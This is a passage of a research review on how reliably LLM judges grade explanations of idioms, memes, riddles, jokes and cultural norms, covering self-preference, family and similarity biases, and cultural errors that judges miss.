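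Three native speakers of Egyptian Arabic labelled the connotation of each expression as positive, negative or neutral. All three agreed on 69% of the idioms and 53% of the proverbs, and the models were tested only on those. This makes the test fair, but it leaves out the expressions that would be hardest to grade. A judge that used one speaker's label as the reference for these would mark down readings that another native speaker holds.

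The models also wrote explanations, which GPT-4.1 compared with a reference and scored from 1 to 5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the GPT models' explanations instead, so that no GPT model would grade its own family. The average score was 3.06 for Arabic proverbs and 2.19 for idioms. Using two judges makes the GPT models' scores hard to compare with the other models' scores, because one judge may be stricter than the other.

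Attia and colleagues checked the judges against human scores on 220 explanations, ten from each model. The scores matched exactly for 62.3% of the explanations. The judges' score was higher than the human score for 29.1% and lower for 8.6%, so it was higher in about three-quarters of the disagreements. The judges' average was 2.15 and the human average 1.94, which is about the gap expected if every disagreement were by a single point. Large errors were therefore probably rare, although some could have cancelled out.

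The judges were much less lenient than Gemini was towards explanations of Igbo culture. Attia and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable enough to use at scale, which seems reasonable for overall averages. The 62.3% is harder to interpret without a weighted kappa, because both averages are near the bottom of the scale. Ten explanations per model are too few to show whether the judges were more lenient with some models than with others.

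### Nonsense with a point, and memes

In *Drivel-ology*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,200 texts in six languages that were written to have more than one layer of meaning. One is "I deeply admire Che Guevara's anti-capitalist spirit, so I bought all his merchandise." They read this as criticism of activism that is only for show. Another reader might say it is about capitalism's ability to make money even from its enemies. Both readings seem right, and an explanation could give either or both.

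Experts wrote one reference explanation for each text, and GPT-4.1 scored the models' explanations from 1 to 5. Wang and colleagues support this choice by citing earlier findings that GPT-based scores align well with human judgments, but those findings may not apply to texts that people themselves find puzzling. GPT-4.1's scores separated the models more clearly than BERTScore, which was high for all of them. DeepSeek V3 averaged 3.59 on the GPT-4.1 scale, and Llama 3 8B averaged 2.63. BERTScore was higher with English instructions, while GPT-4.1 gave slightly higher scores with Mandarin ones, so a researcher who used only one measure could draw the wrong conclusion about which language works better.

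In *I Came, I Saw, I Explained*, Zhou, Mohammad and colleagues (2026) point out that the field lacks well-defined criteria for explanations of figurative meaning. They had eight models label whether a meme contained a metaphor, irony or another figure of speech and explain the label. Two people then rated explanations of 90 memes on seven criteria. Two criteria concern the model's label, including whether the explanation supports it. The other five concern the meme, including whether the explanation covers the important parts of the image and whether it contains anything made up.

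The two raters reached a kappa of 0.79, which is high for a five-point scale. They were the paper's first author and a student assistant, and they discussed their ratings after the first 15 memes, so two strangers would probably agree less. Separating the criteria was useful because models often chose the right label and then justified it with details that were not in the meme. A judge that checked only whether the explanation supported the label would miss these invented details.

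An explanation counts as correct if it conveys what the person who posted the meme meant. This criterion is hard for anyone to apply, because the raters could not ask that person. People can also disagree about whether a meme contains a figure of speech at all. In one of the three meme collections, the original annotators' agreement on the labels had a kappa of only 0.42.

### Riddles from 62 communities

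*CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is by far the largest test of whether judges recognise valid alternatives. It is indirect evidence here because it grades short answers to riddles rather than explanations. For the dataset, 167 volunteers wrote 6,191 riddles in 51 languages. The riddles come from 62 communities, each defined by a language and a country, such as Spanish in Cuba. At least one other native speaker checked each riddle.

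One German riddle has the clue "Name of the German 9/11". Germans write the day before the month, so "9/11" here means 9 November, the date of several turning points in German history. The reference answer is "Schicksalstag" ("day of fate"). A native speaker gave full marks to "Schicksalstag der Deutschen" ("the Germans' day of fate") and no marks to an answer naming the attacks of 11 September 2001. The speaker also gave no marks to "9. November", because it is the day's date and not its name, though another grader might have given it partial credit.

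Graders give a wrong answer 0, an admission of ignorance 1, a partly correct answer 2 and a correct answer 3. They also choose among 13 narrower types, such as "hallucinated" or "different valid answer".

Nguyen and colleagues collected 170,520 responses from 28 model configurations. Simple rules scored exact matches, blanks and "don't know" answers. Native speakers labelled 68,067 distinct answers, which covered 59% of all responses because models often gave the same answer. Two judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, graded the rest, and a score counted only if they agreed. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, with 79.4% of its answers correct, but no model got more than 22% right in Lumasaba (Uganda) or Mongondow (Indonesia).

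The writers were told to give each riddle a single exact answer, usually of one to four words. Even so, exact matching would have missed about 47% of the correct responses. Many of these differed only in wording, but some were different answers that also fitted the clues. About one in six of the responses that rules or people marked correct were labelled "different valid answer". The share would presumably be higher for metaphors, whose authors rarely aim for a single reading.

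Nguyen and colleagues had a second native speaker relabel some of the answers so they could compare judges with people. The table gives kappa for 4,018 answers from 19 communities.

| Raters compared | Correct or not | Score from 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Two native speakers | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| One judge and one native speaker | 0.79–0.81 | 0.79–0.83 |

By this standard, either judge could stand in for a native speaker. Adding ten graded examples to the prompt changed the kappa for correctness by only about 0.01. But most of the communities whose riddles were hardest for models had no second labeller, so human–human agreement is unknown where a judge is most likely to lack the necessary knowledge. Human–human kappa was also much lower on the 13 detailed types, at 0.41 even with partial credit for near matches.

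### Valid answers rejected and near misses accepted

The judges have a serious weakness that does not show in the overall kappa. Each judge rejected 25–29% of the answers that native speakers labelled as different but valid, compared with about 5% of those labelled simply as correct. They did this even though their prompt stated that an answer could differ from the reference and still be right.

If these rates applied to all the correct answers that native speakers labelled, a single judge would reject about 14% of them, and more than three quarters of the rejected answers would be valid alternatives. This is a rough calculation that is not in the paper. The rates are uncertain because native speakers often disagreed about whether an answer was a valid alternative or a paraphrase of the reference. They may also have disagreed about whether some of the alternatives were valid.

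The judges also accepted wrong answers, especially from the strongest models. The Gemini judge accepted 24.6% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that native speakers had rejected, and 19.8% of the rejected answers from GPT-5.5. A preference for a related model might explain some of the difference, but it cannot explain why the GPT-5.5 figure is also high.

A better explanation may be that strong models make more plausible mistakes. One riddle from the Konkani-speaking community in India describes a layered sweet made at Christmas. The answer is a pudding called bebinca, but GPT-5.5 answered "kuswar", the platter of Christmas sweets that includes it. A grader who doesn't know Goan food could easily accept that answer. Individual judges accepted about 58% of the wrong answers that most closely resembled the reference.

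Requiring both judges to agree reduced the share of wrong answers accepted to 9.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6.9% for GPT-5.5. If the judges had graded every answer, accepting wrong answers would have raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by about five percentage points with the Gemini judge alone and about two with the pair, although rejected valid answers would have offset some of this. Using both judges cannot remove every error because they shared about two thirds of their mistakes. When the judges disagreed, the native speakers also disagreed 27% of the time, compared with about 3% when the judges agreed, so answers on which the judges disagree are good candidates for human review.

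Agreement with native speakers also varied between communities, with a kappa of 0.98 for Belarusian and Catalan but only 0.65 for Swahili. These figures appear to come from a combined method that uses the judges' verdict when the two agree and the human label when they don't. If so, both judges made every remaining error, and either judge alone would probably do worse. The Swahili labels all came from one person, so the low figure might partly reflect that person's labeling habits.

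Swahili is not typical of languages with little text online. With the combined method, kappa averaged 0.88 for the languages with the least text and 0.92 for those with the most. So a developer cannot tell from the amount of text alone where the judges will fail, and would need some human labels from each community.

These results probably overstate how well the same judges would grade explanations. The models gave a sentence or two of reasoning with each answer, but the judges saw only the answer. A model that guessed "Schicksalstag" without understanding the date would get full marks. To grade an explanation, the judge would also have to decide whether the model had interpreted the clue correctly, and an interpretation can be worded in many more ways than the name of a day.

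## Judges that favour models like themselves

In the riddle study, the Gemini judge accepted many wrong answers from a Gemini model, but nearly as many from GPT-5.5. Three biases could contribute to such errors. A judge with self-preference tends to overrate its own outputs, and one with family preference tends to overrate those of models from the same developer or lineage. A judge with similarity bias tends to overrate any model that makes the same mistakes as it does, whoever built that model.

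Researchers have proposed a different cause for each. A judge may recognise its own text and favour it. It may also prefer text with low perplexity, meaning text in which it can easily predict each next word, and related models tend to write alike. Models trained on much the same data may also learn the same errors. A judge that mistakes the hole in the cave cartoon for the modern architecture will approve of an explanation that makes the same mistake, even if the writing style is unfamiliar.

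Most of the evidence comes from chatbot answers and exam questions, so it applies only indirectly to explanations of jokes, emotions or figures of speech.

### Separating bias from quality

A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, had Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B each compare Qwen's answers with Llama's. Qwen chose its own 52.3% of the time, and Llama chose Qwen's 50.0% of the time. That gap could reflect mild self-preference, but a panel of three unrelated models chose Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen had, if anything, underrated its own answers. The panel is a rough standard, since it agreed with human annotators on only 74 of 100 comparisons.

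A judge that got a difficult question wrong may also be unable to recognise the right answer, and will then sometimes vote for a wrong one regardless of which model wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, corrected for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. When Llama 4 Scout judged answers to questions about long passages, its own wrong answers had a 35.3% chance of beating a correct one, on average, compared with about 28.8% for other models' wrong answers, so only 6.5 points count as self-preference. Two smaller judges were less likely to choose their own wrong answers than other models'.

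Across 16 models and 9 datasets, this kind of uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. Some bias remained, and Gemma 2 9B still favoured its own inferior answers to general instructions by 22.9 points. HumorBench found no significant advantage for GPT-4o's own explanations, which is consistent with these results, although its sample was too small to provide much evidence.

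Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared only answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored almost equally. Of the 20 judges, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral. The bias ranged from +0.307 for LongCat-Flash to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where 0.1 means that a judge chose its own answer ten percentage points more often than expected. These figures depend on the two scorers. If they overrated Claude's answers, for example, Claude would seem biased against itself even if its judgements were unbiased.

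Sixteen of the 100 tasks in that study asked for an explanation, though not of a joke. Seven judges significantly favoured their own answers on these tasks, with an average bias of 0.25. This is the most relevant result in the study, but it is unreliable because the paper's two tables of results by task disagree. For example, one table gives the bias of a Qwen3 model on text generation as 0.86, and the other gives it as 0.336.

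A judge can also appear to favour itself on one measure but not on another. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, a GPT judge called Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did on a scale from 0 to 5, yet ranked its own answer above 93.7% of its competitors' answers. This can happen when a judge scores every answer strictly but is less strict with its own. When the study compared rankings to remove the effect of strictness, every judge showed some self-preference.

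### Recognising its own text

Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested whether judges favour their own answers because they recognise them. The judges compared answers to multiple-choice questions about long passages, each with a short explanation. When a judge's own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, preferring its own answer correlated at 0.63 with recognising it in a separate test.

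To make it harder for judges to recognise their own answers, Mahbub and Feng replaced two words in each with synonyms. Mistral Small then chose the rival's correct answer 33.5% of the time, up from 26.8%, and Kimi K2's rate rose from 28.8% to 32.2%. Human raters found the original and altered answers equally good, so the increases probably did not occur because the synonyms made the answers worse.

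But self-recognition cannot fully explain this bias. Mistral Small identified its own text only 8.3% of the time, yet it preferred its own wrong answers in nearly three quarters of these comparisons. Some of that preference presumably reflects the uncertainty that Roytburg and colleagues found when they reran this test with other judges.

Mahbub and Feng then had the judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. They expected the bias to shrink further, but it grew. With no difference in style to go by, the judge seemed to choose the answer it agreed with. Disguising who wrote a joke explanation would therefore do little to stop a judge from favouring a misreading it shares with the writer.

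They also found that stronger judges were worse at rejecting their own wrong answers, whereas Chen and colleagues found less self-preference in larger models. These findings can both be true because Chen and colleagues counted all comparisons. A strong judge's own answer is seldom the worse one, so wrongly preferring it in those few cases adds little to the total.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested for self-preference with writing style removed. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each repeatedly chose 20 of 200 ready-made story elements, then rated all the models' selections from 1 to 7. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points above the others, but most other judges also rated them highly. After adjustment for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, self-preference fell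 to 0.003 points among eight judges, excluding two that gave nearly everything the same scores. With those two included, it was 0.181 points, though a more flexible analysis of all ten judges found no significant effect. The experiment did not test favouritism based on writing style, because the selections contained none of the models' own writing.

Labelling a selection "your own" instead of the work of "another language model" raised the scores the judge gave it by 0.29 to 0.57 points, depending on the criterion. The effect was the same whether or not the label was true.

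### Family preference in a crossed panel

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured family preference separately from self-preference by never showing a judge its own output. Judges from four open model families compared answers from every pair of families on 194 general prompts, in both orders, for 9,312 judgments. The table shows the share of comparisons that each family's answers won. If a judge's choice changed when the answers swapped places, each answer got half a win.

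| Family of the evaluated model | Support from the related judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

Every model family scored higher when graded by its related judge, by 6.7 points overall (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4). For comparison, the median gap between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval, a popular leaderboard, was 1.1 points.

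Testing for this bias here requires comparing different judges' verdicts on the same family. Comparing a judge's verdicts on its own family with its verdicts on the others would mostly measure answer quality, because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. That comparison makes the Qwen judge look heavily biased, with a gap of 16 points, and the Yi judge look fair.

Adjusting for answer length, style and estimated quality did not reduce the effect. Adjusting for human verdicts on 248 pairs did not reduce it either, but the two annotators agreed only moderately (kappa 0.48), so small differences in quality could have gone unnoticed.

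Familiarity explained more of the family effect. On average, judges gave each word in a related model's answer about twice the probability they gave words in other answers, and adjusting for this cut the estimated effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues do not conclude that familiarity causes the bias, because good writing may both be easier to predict and deserve a higher score.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The effect drops to 3.7 points without the Qwen judge. Judges also reversed 55.4% of their verdicts when the answers swapped places. Counting these reversals as half a win each may hide some family preference. All four families are well behind the newest models, and the study included no closed models such as GPT or Gemini.

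### Judges and models that make the same mistakes

Excluding relatives would not help if a judge also favours unrelated models that think as it does. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this with a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy. Because accurate models often agree by chance, the measure has the same form as Cohen's kappa:

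κₚ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the probability that the two models choose the same option, averaged over a set of multiple-choice questions. It is calculated from the probabilities the models assign to every option, so two models that make different mistakes count as disagreeing. The expected agreement, c_exp, is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. If two models are each right half the time on questions with ten options, c_exp is 0.5 × 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.5) / 9, or about 0.278. If they actually agree with probability 0.60, their similarity is (0.60 − 0.278) / (1 − 0.278), or about 0.45.

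Goel and colleagues gave 39 models 8,707 exam questions twice, once with answer options, to measure the models' similarity to the judges, and once without. Nine judge models then marked the open-ended answers right or wrong without seeing reference answers. On average, a model's similarity to a judge correlated at 0.84 with the score that judge gave it. Much of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models tend both to resemble a capable judge and to deserve high scores. After adjustment for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65 and remained significant for all nine judges.

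In one case, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Qwen2.5 7B had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and Llama 51%. This is also an example of family preference, and the study does not fully separate the two biases. It also shows only a correlation, because nobody can easily make a model less similar to a judge without changing its abilities.

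The judges' lack of a reference probably matters a great deal, because a judge with only its own knowledge to go by will naturally approve of mistakes it would make itself. A reference explanation should help but won't necessarily solve the problem, since the two judges in the riddle study had reference answers and still shared about two thirds of their mistakes.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable the models were, the more alike their mistakes were, even when the models came from different developers. If that trend has continued, judges from different developers may now be less independent of each other than they were.

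### Machine-written jokes in Oogiri

The best evidence from humour concerns how funny jokes are, not how well they are explained. In Oogiri, a Japanese comedy game, players give a funny reply to a prompt. For the prompt "Tear a coupon to pieces and say one line", a popular human reply was "A funeral director shouldn't say things like, 'See you next time!'" GPT-4.1 replied "So, this makes it zero calories now, right?"

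Sakabe, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor*, collected replies written by people and by three models to 200 prompts. Four native Japanese speakers rated each reply from 0 to 4, and the same three models also acted as judges. The table gives average ratings for overall funniness. The human replies are grouped into tiers by the votes they received on the websites where they first appeared.

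| Reply | People | GPT-4.1 as judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, most votes | 2.56 | 2.64 | 3.36 | 2.78 |
| Human, average votes | 1.91 | 2.60 | 3.30 | 2.61 |
| Human, fewest votes | 1.23 | 2.46 | 3.24 | 2.53 |
| Taken from another prompt | 0.68 | 2.41 | 3.29 | 2.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.80 | 2.95 | 3.35 | 2.89 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.62 | 2.90 | 3.20 | 2.85 |
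| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.50 | 2.79 | 3.16 | 2.83 |

Human raters placed all three models below the middle human tier. The model judges rated the models' replies about as highly as the best human replies, with GPT-4.1 and Claude rating them slightly higher.

Sakabe and colleagues call this self-preference, but the table suggests a broader preference for machine-written replies. GPT-4.1 and Claude both rated Gemini's replies above their own, as people did. Relative to its average score for the three models, each judge rated its own replies only 0.04 to 0.06 points higher than the other two judges did (this calculation is not in the paper). The broader preference is much larger. People rated the models' replies about a quarter of a point below the middle human tier, while GPT-4.1 and Claude rated them about a quarter of a point above it.

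The judges were also poor at recognising failed jokes. They rated replies taken from an unrelated prompt between 2.18 and 3.29, while people rated them 0.68, and their funniness ratings correlated only weakly with human ratings (rank correlations of 0.17 to 0.27). A judge that is bad at rating jokes may still grade explanations well, but if the bias towards models comes from favouring the way they write, it could affect grades for explanations too.

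### Why more judges may not help

Averaging over a panel of judges reduces errors that differ from judge to judge, but not errors they all share. If every judge overrates machine-written explanations by half a point, the panel's average for those explanations will also be half a point too high, however many judges it includes.

The same limit applies to votes. When the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth

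n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. At the correlation of 0.391 that Kohli measured, five judges are worth 1.95 votes, and four more add less than a quarter of a vote. Even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Kohli estimates that the ceiling lies between 2.3 and 3.1, depending on the dataset, and that weighting the judges differently cannot overcome it.

A shared bias also makes judges agree more, so high agreement within a panel can be misleading. *JuryProbe* (2026) tests whether judges miss the same factual errors. If they do, and accepting a claim would be risky, it sends the claim to be checked against evidence even when the panel agrees.

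Excluding judges from the same developer as the model being rated does not remove a bias that all the judges share. In Contreras (2026), *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated responses from 25 models, but never those from their own developer. Their verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with the models' average word counts, compared with 0.44 for 151 human raters. The judges seem to have relied more on length, while people may have paid more attention to whether the extra words were useful.

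The difference is probably smaller than it looks, because the human ratings were noisy. Their reliability was only 0.31, so even a perfect predictor would be expected to correlate with them at no more than about 0.56. Correcting for this noise would raise the human figure from 0.44 to about 0.79. This rough calculation is not in the paper, and all these figures are uncertain because they are based on only 25 models.

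The study may offer better evidence of a shared bias in its questionnaires, which the evaluated models filled in about their own behaviour. Their answers about responsiveness, which includes adapting to the user and engaging with the request, correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. Adjusting for length and formatting did not remove the correlation with the judges' ratings. Models may therefore have a common standard of helpfulness that differs somewhat from people's, although the difference between the two correlations was only just significant (p = 0.042).

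### Excluding relatives and disguising authorship

The most direct remedy for self-preference and family preference is to exclude the evaluated model and its relatives from judging. In the crossed-panel study, panels with one judge related to one of the two competitors reached a different result from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. Some of those differences may have arisen because the judges were sensitive to the order of the answers.

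Excluding related judges is harder when the evaluated models come from every major family, because giving each model only unrelated judges makes the scores hard to compare, as in the Arabic study. It is safer to have every judge score every model and publish each judge's scores separately, as Wang and colleagues did for MemeBench.

Hiding the names of the evaluated models takes no extra effort and prevents the labelling effect that Chae and colleagues found. A further step is to disguise the style of the answers. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite all the answers in a common style, Llama 3.1 8B's self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and Qwen2.5 7B's from 8.4 to 5.9.

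Rewriting explanations of jokes is risky because a small change in wording can introduce or remove a mistake. Chen and colleagues checked that the rewritten answers kept roughly the same overall meaning, but that check could easily miss a swap of "hole" for "cave". Replacing a couple of words with synonyms is less risky, but a pun may depend on one of those words.

Asking the judge to compare answers on one quality at a time can reduce self-preference without changing the answers' text. Yang and colleagues had four strongly biased judges compare answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, which reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. The reduction for LongCat-Flash was 69.9%, so the average for the other three must have been much smaller. Asking judges to reason before giving a verdict was less effective and sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

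## Cultural errors that judges miss

A judge can penalise an explanation for missing a local reference only if it notices the omission. *Chumor 2.0* (He, He and colleagues, 2025), a study of Chinese humour, discusses a joke in which Xiaoming gets hair extensions during the first lunar month and brings an uncle back to life. According to a popular Chinese superstition, a haircut in that month will kill your uncle, so extensions, the reverse of a haircut, revive him. GPT-4o missed the superstition and explained the joke as a pun on the Chinese word for hair extensions and a New Year custom of "receiving blessings".

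An explanation like this can pass when the judge has the same gap as the evaluated model. The evaluated model lacks information about the superstition, or fails to connect it with the joke, so it falls back on a kind of explanation that works for jokes everywhere, in this case a pun. The judge then detects no error and accepts the explanation. A careful judge could still object, because the supposed pun doesn't explain why the uncle came back to life.

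Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, provide evidence for the first step, though not from humour. They asked three models for advice about everyday situations without naming the country. The advice fitted the norms of five English-speaking countries, including Australia and the United States, 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of the other 70 countries. Naming the country reduced the gap to between 7 and 9 points.

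A reference explanation by a native speaker interrupts the second step. Once the judge has read about the superstition, it only has to check whether the graded explanation mentions it.

But a reference leaves out whatever its writer takes for granted, such as the joke's playful tone. An explanation that mentioned the superstition but treated the joke as a touching story about grief would match the reference and still sound odd to a Chinese reader.

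The reference could also be wrong, and the judge might follow it anyway. When Arif and colleagues named the country but added a false norm, the share of answers that fitted the real norm fell from 58–75% to 16–43%, depending on the model. Blocking the false norm inside the models restored the right answer in most cases, so the models usually had the information they needed to answer correctly. The models were giving advice, and they might follow false norms less often when judging, but a mistaken reference could clearly harm their grading.

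### Finding errors in stories and advice

The story about grief would be a thick cultural error, meaning that no stated fact is wrong but a local reader notices a wrong connotation, a poor fit or missing context. *JuICE* (2026) tests whether judges notice such errors, but it is indirect evidence here because its texts are stories, creative ideas and practical advice rather than explanations.

Three models wrote 1,050 responses about life in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, in English and in each country's main language. The researchers recruited 44 native speakers who had spent at least half their lives in the relevant country. Two of them read each response, highlighted anything that seemed culturally or linguistically wrong and explained why. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 did the same. Native speakers then checked the highlighted passages, and the researchers kept an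 error only if every checker agreed. This left 7,470 errors, about 40% of them thick.

Ten judges, most of them newer models, then searched the responses for errors. A judge got credit if the passage it marked overlapped sufficiently with a known error. Precision is the share of the judge's marked passages that match a known error, and recall is the share of known errors that it finds. The F1 score combines the two:

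F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest F1 score at 0.51, with a precision of 0.46 and a recall of 0.55. GPT-5.5 was close behind with an F1 of 0.50. Claude Opus 4.7 had higher precision (0.55) but lower recall (0.36) than Gemini. The precision figures are probably too low, because the dataset doesn't include every error and the judges may have found real ones that the annotators missed.

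The table shows the range of recall for the six judges with the best F1 scores.

| Type of error | Example | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language mistake | Using the Indonesian word for soybeans to mean soy milk | 36–72% |
| False cultural fact | Naming a degree that an Indonesian university doesn't offer | 38–69% |
| Wrong scope | Saying that Indonesia expects modest dress only at religious sites | 28–47% |
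| Wrong connotation | Treating the scent of jasmine as a sign of peace in Indonesia, where it suggests spirits and death | 25–55% |
| Missing context | Giving a football fan in a Seoul sports bar a soda, with no sign of the usual beer | 19–31% |

The judges did worst at detecting missing context, perhaps partly because an omission has no natural place in the text. A judge could notice that the beer is missing and highlight the bar, while the annotator highlighted the soda. The researchers also had judges label whole sentences as right or wrong, and recall for missing context was again low, at 10–31%. Small differences in highlighting are therefore unlikely to explain the low recall, but a judge could still attach the omission to a different sentence than the annotator did.

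The soda example also shows that some of these errors are debatable. According to the annotation, a fan might drink soda, and the soda feels only slightly out of place.

JuICE gives no comparable score for a native speaker working alone, so it is hard to tell how poor an F1 of 0.51 is. Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cultural Alignment*, asked members of five African communities to mark the culturally relevant passages in stories, and pairs of raters from the same community reached an average F1 of 0.42. That task was different, but the result suggests that people also disagree a lot about which words to highlight. The lower recall for thick errors is therefore stronger evidence of a weakness in judges than the overall score is.

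Fact-checking can't replace a judge in finding cultural errors. One response connected *han*, a Korean word for collective grief, with funerals. A web search confirmed the definition, but the annotators objected because han is a much broader, historical feeling than mourning for the dead. A method that checked the responses' cultural claims against Google results and counted unsupported claims as errors had an F1 of only 0.12.

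### Errors first proposed by models

One objection to JuICE is that models helped create the standard it uses to test judges. Gemini 3 Pro proposed an average of 4.9 errors per response and GPT-5.1 3.3, compared with 2.3 for the human annotators. Native speakers accepted the models' proposals 84–93% of the time, depending on the model, country and language, and other annotators' proposals 64–87% of the time. They may have deferred to a fluent explanation of an error they would not have noticed themselves. A larger share of the models' proposals were also obvious errors, which would be easier to accept. Thick errors, which are less obvious, made up 24% of those GPT-5.1 found and 39% of those Gemini found, compared with 46.5% of those people found.

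The objection matters most for the ranking of judges. A newer Gemini model may look good partly because it finds the same errors as Gemini 3 Pro. The highest recall on the errors that people found was 0.48, for Gemini 3 Flash, down from 0.58 on the full set. Gemini 3.1 Pro no longer had the highest F1, and no judge had an F1 above 0.26.

That last figure is too harsh because it counts a correctly identified error as a false alarm if only a model had originally proposed it. Recall is fairer, and it was again lower for thick errors than for factual and language mistakes, so the judges' weakness doesn't depend on the errors that models proposed.

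The average F1 across 14 judges was lowest for the United States (0.21) and highest for responses in Bengali (0.42), which doesn't fit a simple account of Western bias. The researchers warn against reading these scores as measures of cultural understanding. Half of the American errors were thick, while the Bengali responses contained many simple language mistakes, which are easier to find.

Using a local model didn't help either. On Korean responses, the Korean model EXAONE 4.5 scored 0.24 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.48.

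### Telling judges what to look for

Judges might miss thick errors because nobody has told them to look for them. JuICE tested this by giving Gemma 4 31B, the best open model in the study, definitions and examples of each type of error. Recall rose from 0.34 to 0.39, but precision fell from 0.60 to 0.52, so F1 rose only from 0.431 to 0.441. Scores varied by about 0.02 between runs, so the gain in F1 could easily be noise.

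Recall rose more for thick errors (6.8 points) than for thin ones (4.5 points). Using only examples of thin errors lowered recall for four of the five thick types, perhaps because they steered the judge toward the wrong things.

For two Gemini judges, definitions and examples raised recall for thick cultural errors by 10 to 12 points on average, but F1 fell slightly because false alarms also increased. This could be a good trade if a native speaker will review everything the judge flags, but if the judge's verdict is final, good explanations would lose marks for errors they don't contain.

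### Why judges do better in CURE

Vo and Koyejo (2026), in *CURE*, report much better results. Their models decided whether a behaviour was acceptable in a particular culture and explained why, usually in two to four sentences. GPT-5 then scored each explanation for one of four qualities:

- coverage, or whether it includes every essential part of the documented norm
- specificity, or whether it describes the norm of the right subgroup
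- connotation, or whether it interprets a cultural symbol correctly
- coherence, or whether it connects the person, the situation and the norm

Three trained annotators rated 400 of the explanations with the same rubrics. The judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.72 to 0.81, and the annotators agreed with one another at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65 to 0.79. Kappa for whether an answer was correct was 0.79 between the judge and people, close to the 0.82 between people. The judge's coherence scores were confounded by length, and adjusting for length raised their correlation with the annotators' scores from 0.75 to the 0.81 reported above.

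Part of the gap between CURE's 0.81 and JuICE's 0.51 arises because the first is a correlation and the second is recall, so the two can't be compared directly. If a judge found exactly half the errors in every response, its error counts would correlate perfectly with the true counts, but its recall would be only 0.5.

The judges' tasks also differ, because CURE's judge gives one score to a short explanation, while JuICE's judges search a text of up to 400 words for specific faults. In one JuICE experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro instead decided whether each of 210 responses as a whole agreed with a documented norm. The 98 responses that passed still contained an average of 6.1 errors, compared with 8.6 for those that failed. One response that passed claimed that modern Korean bakeries sometimes put black garlic in chocolate truffles or ice cream. This fits a documented norm about sweet garlic bread,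 but Korean annotators knew of no such desserts.

The third difference, and probably the most important, is that CURE's rubrics supply the cultural knowledge. Connotation had the highest correlation in CURE, where the judge was given a description of the symbol. JuICE's judges were not told what jasmine suggests in Indonesia, for example, and they missed about half or more of the connotation errors.

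The human ratings have the same limitation. CURE covers norms from well over a hundred countries, and three annotators can't be locals in most of them. Its correlations show that a judge and a careful reader usually agree on whether an explanation matches a written norm, but not whether a local reader would find the explanation right.

### Stories for five African communities

The study by Ochieng and colleagues helps separate these explanations because it reports whole-text correlations, as CURE does, but gives the judges no local norms. Its 199 illustrated stories follow people managing diabetes in everyday life, so this evidence is also indirect. Nineteen people from the five communities rated how well the stories fitted their own culture, from 0 to 100, and five judges, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, used the same scale.

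The table gives the range across the five judges. Rater agreement is the intraclass correlation for a single rater.

| Community | Raters | Rater agreement | Human mean | Correlation with judges | Judge mean minus human mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo (Kenya) | 6 | 0.63 | 65.6 | 0.82 to 0.89 | −6 to +6 |
| Hausa (Nigeria) | 3 | 0.81 | 57.4 | 0.67 to 0.80 | +1 to +7 |
| Kikuyu (Kenya) | 4 | 0.60 | 76.2 | 0.50 to 0.64 | −16 to −2 |
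| Xichangana (Mozambique) | 4 | 0.33 | 24.5 | 0.39 to 0.51 | +36 to +45 |
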